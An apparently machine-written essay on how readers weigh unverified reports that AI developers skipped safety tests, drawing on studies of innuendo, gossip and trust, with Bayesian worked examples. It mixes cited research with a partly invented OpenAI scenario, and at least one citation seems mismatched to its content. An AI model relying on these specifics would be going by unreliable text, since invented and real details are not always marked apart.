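In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about strangers. Some headlines stated that a man had links to the Mafia, some asked whether he had, some denied it, and some reported only that he had arrived in the city. The question did almost as much damage to his image as the statement, and even the denial left him looking worse than the neutral headline.

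Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) suggest in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people treat a leading question as evidence because they assume whoever asks it has some basis for it. This is often reasonable. Newspapers rarely ask whether a random citizen belongs to the Mafia, and even a headline saying that he doesn't belong shows that somebody suspected him. Readers are wrong only if they give such a hint as much weight as a finding.

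Implied claims are also hard to correct. Across three experiments, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* found that corrections worked much less well when a news report had implied something false than when it had stated it. In the GPT-4o story, the early party invitations implied that OpenAI would have launched the model whatever the tests showed, but nobody had stated this, so OpenAI had no explicit claim to rebut.

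*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* reports that a headline about one person changed readers' impressions of another person whose face was printed with the article. A photograph of Sam Altman above a story about Microsoft's test in India might similarly change readers' impressions of him.

Journalists use words such as "allegedly" to keep readers from taking a claim as fact. *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this works. Thirty-two people in Germany learned to associate strangers' faces with neutral acts, with serious wrongdoing stated as fact, or with the same wrongdoing introduced by phrases like "people say". Participants later judged 95% of the faces negatively when the wrongdoing had been stated as fact, 93% when it had been presented as gossip, and 7% when the acts were neutral. On a five-point scale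 of likability, they rated the people in the stated-fact group 1.82 and the targets of gossip 1.84.

Participants had to choose between "negative" and "neutral", which hides differences of degree. Someone who thinks a man probably bullied his apprentice will choose "negative" whether she puts the probability at 0.6 or 0.95. The liking scale could record such differences, but the answers on it still barely differed.

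The qualifiers also created only a little doubt. A separate group of 38 people rated the trustworthiness of the stated facts at 6.65 and of the gossip at 5.70, on a scale from 1 to 11. If these ratings correspond roughly to probabilities of 0.57 and 0.47, gossip should have done about 83% as much damage as fact, which would put liking at about 2.1 instead of 1.84. So participants overreacted to the gossip, but by less than the nearly identical judgements suggest.

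Distrust of the outlet may not help much either. *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* found that emotional headlines shaped what readers thought of people, whether or not the readers trusted the source. Doubt can also wear off. According to PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, people at first believed headlines with sensational openings less than plain ones, but the difference had faded after two weeks in one study and after 54 days in another.

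### Accusations that nobody corrects

Most experiments on false accusations examine what happens after a correction, but they usually include a group that never sees the correction. The public is in the same position as that group after most insider reports.

Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, told some of their 185 online participants that a university's ethics committee had demanded a psychologist retract an article. Participants rated their trust in him twice, from −5 to +5. Those who heard nothing further rated him −0.30 and then −0.28. Those who learned that he had been wrongly accused raised their rating from −0.16 to 1.85. A control group that never heard the accusation gave him 1.63 on the second rating. A second study with 358 people and an invented researcher gave a similar result.

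This full recovery is encouraging for a company that can prove its innocence. But participants learned of the exoneration minutes after the accusation, and the exoneration covered every allegation. A developer's denial alone is much weaker evidence than an exoneration like that.

Other studies find that information can keep affecting people's reasoning after a correction, which is called the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the classic experiment, in which people read about a warehouse fire that seemed to result from a careless storage decision. Many still relied on that explanation after learning that it was wrong.

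*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect with mock social media posts about fictional candidates. The analysis covered two experiments in the United States, with 437 and 517 participants. An uncorrected accusation of misconduct lowered a candidate's immediate ratings by 1.39 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.49 in the other. When a second post refuted the accusation, ratings were still 0.56 and 0.50 standard deviations lower. Two days later, in the second experiment, they were 0.64 lower without a refutation and 0.27 lower with one.

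Forgetting can't explain all of this, because the effect on ratings remained when Cohen and colleagues counted only cases where participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen. The effect on immediate ratings was stronger among people who said they relied on intuition, younger people, and those who knew less about digital media.

The newest of these experiments had mixed results. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with about 300 Americans, who read 27 statements about a man called John. Depending on the experiment, one statement said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head or cut down his neighbours' tree. In all three, the claim made participants like him less if nobody retracted it. A retraction removed about four-fifths of the damage from the affair and the kicked dog, and all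 of it from the tree. The researchers could distinguish the remaining damage from chance only for the dog, and the combined result of the three experiments was inconclusive.

These studies give good evidence that an unresolved accusation does substantial harm. The evidence that harm persists after a clear exoneration is weaker, and whether it persists seems to depend on the accusation. A developer therefore has more to gain from resolving a dispute than pessimistic accounts of misinformation suggest.

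### What a company could say, and what nobody has tested here

How the company answers may affect what the public believes. In *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) had participants read news dispatches hinting that a fictional state senator had resigned because of misconduct. A different explanation for the resignation countered the suspicion better than a denial did, even though strong evidence supported the denial. A developer accused of skipping a test might therefore do better to explain why the employee saw no record of it, for example because another team ran it on its own machines, than to insist that the test took place.

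In four experiments, Hess and Hagen (2006, *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*) found that people believed gossip less when there was a harmless alternative explanation or when the person spreading it was a rival of its target. The effect of rivalry suggests that readers would discount an allegation from a former employee who now works for a competitor.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show each of 4,000 people one of eight versions of a story about a skipped safety test, varying whether the tester gives her name, whether the newspaper has seen a document and whether the company issues a specific denial. With 2,000 people in each group being compared, they could detect differences of about three percentage points in the share who believe the tester. They should ask separately about the skipped test and about the company's testing in general,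 since readers may change their minds about one much more than the other.

### Why trust falls faster than it recovers

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news generally had a larger effect than good news. The good news that increased trust most was that a board of local citizens could legally shut the plant down.

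Bayes' rule can produce this asymmetry even for an unbiased observer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an unreliable developer has a lapse in 30% of releases and a reliable one in 5%. A proven lapse multiplies the odds that the developer is unreliable by 6. Proof that it ran a test properly multiplies the odds that it is reliable by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, because even unreliable developers run most of their tests properly. An observer would need to see about six properly run tests to offset one lapse.

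The calculation justifies a strong reaction to a proven lapse, but an unverified report deserves a smaller one.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. They also examined prior beliefs, since people who already dislike a technology may find bad news about it more convincing. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply in which people's reactions depended on both their initial trust in the industry and whether the news was good or bad.

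### What an opinion poll can show

Suppose a polling company finds that 50% of the public trusts OpenAI's safety claims in early September 2026 and 42% does in late October. (These figures are invented.) The two polls can't show how much of the drop was due to the New York Times story of 29 September about ignored warnings, because other events could also have contributed. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in September, and in October it disclosed a recording device in a conference room and David Robinson resigned.

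Chance is another possible cause. With 1,000 people in each poll, a difference of up to about four points could easily be sampling error. Comparing readers of the story with people who missed it doesn't isolate the story's effect either, because those who follow news about AI safety may have trusted OpenAI less to begin with.

A pollster could compare companies instead. If trust in OpenAI fell by eight points and trust in Anthropic by six over the same weeks, most of OpenAI's fall probably came from something that affected both. But this comparison can understate the story's effect if readers concluded from the story that all AI developers ignore their staff. Showing the story to a random half of participants would be more reliable, at least for measuring its immediate effect.

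A yes-or-no poll can also make a modest change of mind look dramatic. Suppose everyone starts with 0.80 confidence in a developer's testing and tells pollsters they trust the company if their confidence is above 0.70. A report that correctly lowers everyone's confidence to 0.67 would cut measured trust from 100% to zero. Real people differ more than this, but a large swing in such a poll does not by itself show that the public overreacted.

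### One tester in five outlets

Repetition makes statements seem truer even when it adds no evidence. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) analysed this illusory truth effect in 567 participants, repeating statements after intervals ranging from minutes to a month. The effect was weaker after longer intervals. Coverage of an insider report is usually concentrated in a day or two, when repetition may be most persuasive.

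Hess and Hagen's results are more reassuring, because their participants believed gossip more when it came from several sources, and more still when those sources were independent. Repetition alone increased belief only among people who found the gossip relatively uninteresting, so it may sway a casual reader of AI news more than someone who follows the story closely.

In the constructed case, the anonymous tester's interview deserved a likelihood ratio of 10.7 for the claim that the run is missing from the log, which put the probability of a lapse at 0.39. Suppose four more outlets then cover the story without finding a new witness or document. A reader who feels slightly surer after each retelling might double her odds each time that the run is missing.

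| Outlet | What it adds | Correct probability of a lapse | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Interview with the tester | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| News agency | A summary of the interview | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Technology site | A livelier headline | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Broadcaster | A professor's reaction to the story | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Magazine | A place in a list of AI scandals | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Her confidence in the developer's testing would fall to about 0.48 instead of 0.67, although only one person has said anything about the log. The Financial Times story of April 2025 about OpenAI's shorter tests spread in a similar way, through City AM, Windows Central, Outsource Accelerator and The Decoder. A reader who saw all five versions was still relying mainly on the Financial Times's eight sources.

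If the later outlets looked for another witness and found none, their coverage should slightly lower her probability of a lapse. Suppose each of the four outlets had a 10% chance of finding a witness if the run was missing and a 1% chance if it wasn't. Four failures then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.68, which lowers the probability from 0.39 to 0.30. Readers seldom know how hard an outlet looked, so 0.39 is usually the safer figure.

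### Too much belief and too little

Repeated coverage can lead a reader to treat a report as proof, and the studies of gossip suggest that one vivid accusation may be enough. The opposite error is to treat "unverified" as "false". The experiments provide much less evidence that people do this, since open accusations nearly always had some effect. However, the participants usually had no reason to defend the accused.

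People's existing opinion of the accused can lead them into either error. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Emily Thorson in which a false allegation about a political candidate's donors continued to hurt him after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the opposing party. Similarly, a critic of OpenAI might remember an allegation and forget the correction, while an admirer might forget the allegation.

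An observer can check whether her opinion of the company is affecting her judgement of the tester by imagining the same tester, with the same access, making the same claim about a rival company. If she would give that claim a different likelihood ratio, she is probably judging the report by which company she likes.

### Believing a report and taking precautions

A defender of strong public reactions could reply that these errors are less serious than they look. If a badly tested model could help someone attack a hospital, the public can't wait for proof, especially when the company holds the only log.

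A large possible harm is a good reason to act on a report, but it doesn't make the report more likely to be true. A hospital could sensibly postpone connecting the model to its patient records when the probability of a lapse is 0.39, because a month's delay would do little harm. A regulator can ask for a log on weak evidence for the same reason. The hospital's managers should still say that a lapse is less likely than not. If they told other hospitals that the developer had skipped the test, those hospitals might count the warning as a second report.

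Baum and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people ignore the word "allegedly" because avoiding a possibly dangerous stranger is an easy precaution. If so, they should pay more attention to the word when the news is good, since there is no threat to avoid. But the 24 participants liked people who had supposedly done something kind almost as much as people who had definitely done it (3.68 and 3.79, compared with 3.29 for neutral information). Caution therefore can't fully explain the pattern, though the sample was small.

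The company's control of the evidence is a better argument because it can change what the observer should believe. Suppose a developer with a complete log has a 30% chance of publishing it within a month of the story, and a developer with a missing run never publishes. A month without the log then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.70, or about 1.4, and raises the probability of a lapse from 0.39 to 0.46. If developers with complete logs published them 80% of the time, the same silence would raise it to 0.70. If no developer ever published its logs, the silence would add nothing. The public could therefore learn more from a refusal if developers normally released such logs.

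A precaution, unlike a belief, can also keep people from finding out that their fear was mistaken. People who avoid a product get no experience with it, so a temporary measure can become permanent without any new evidence. The hospital should decide at the start what would end its delay, such as an auditor's statement that the log shows a complete run on the released model.
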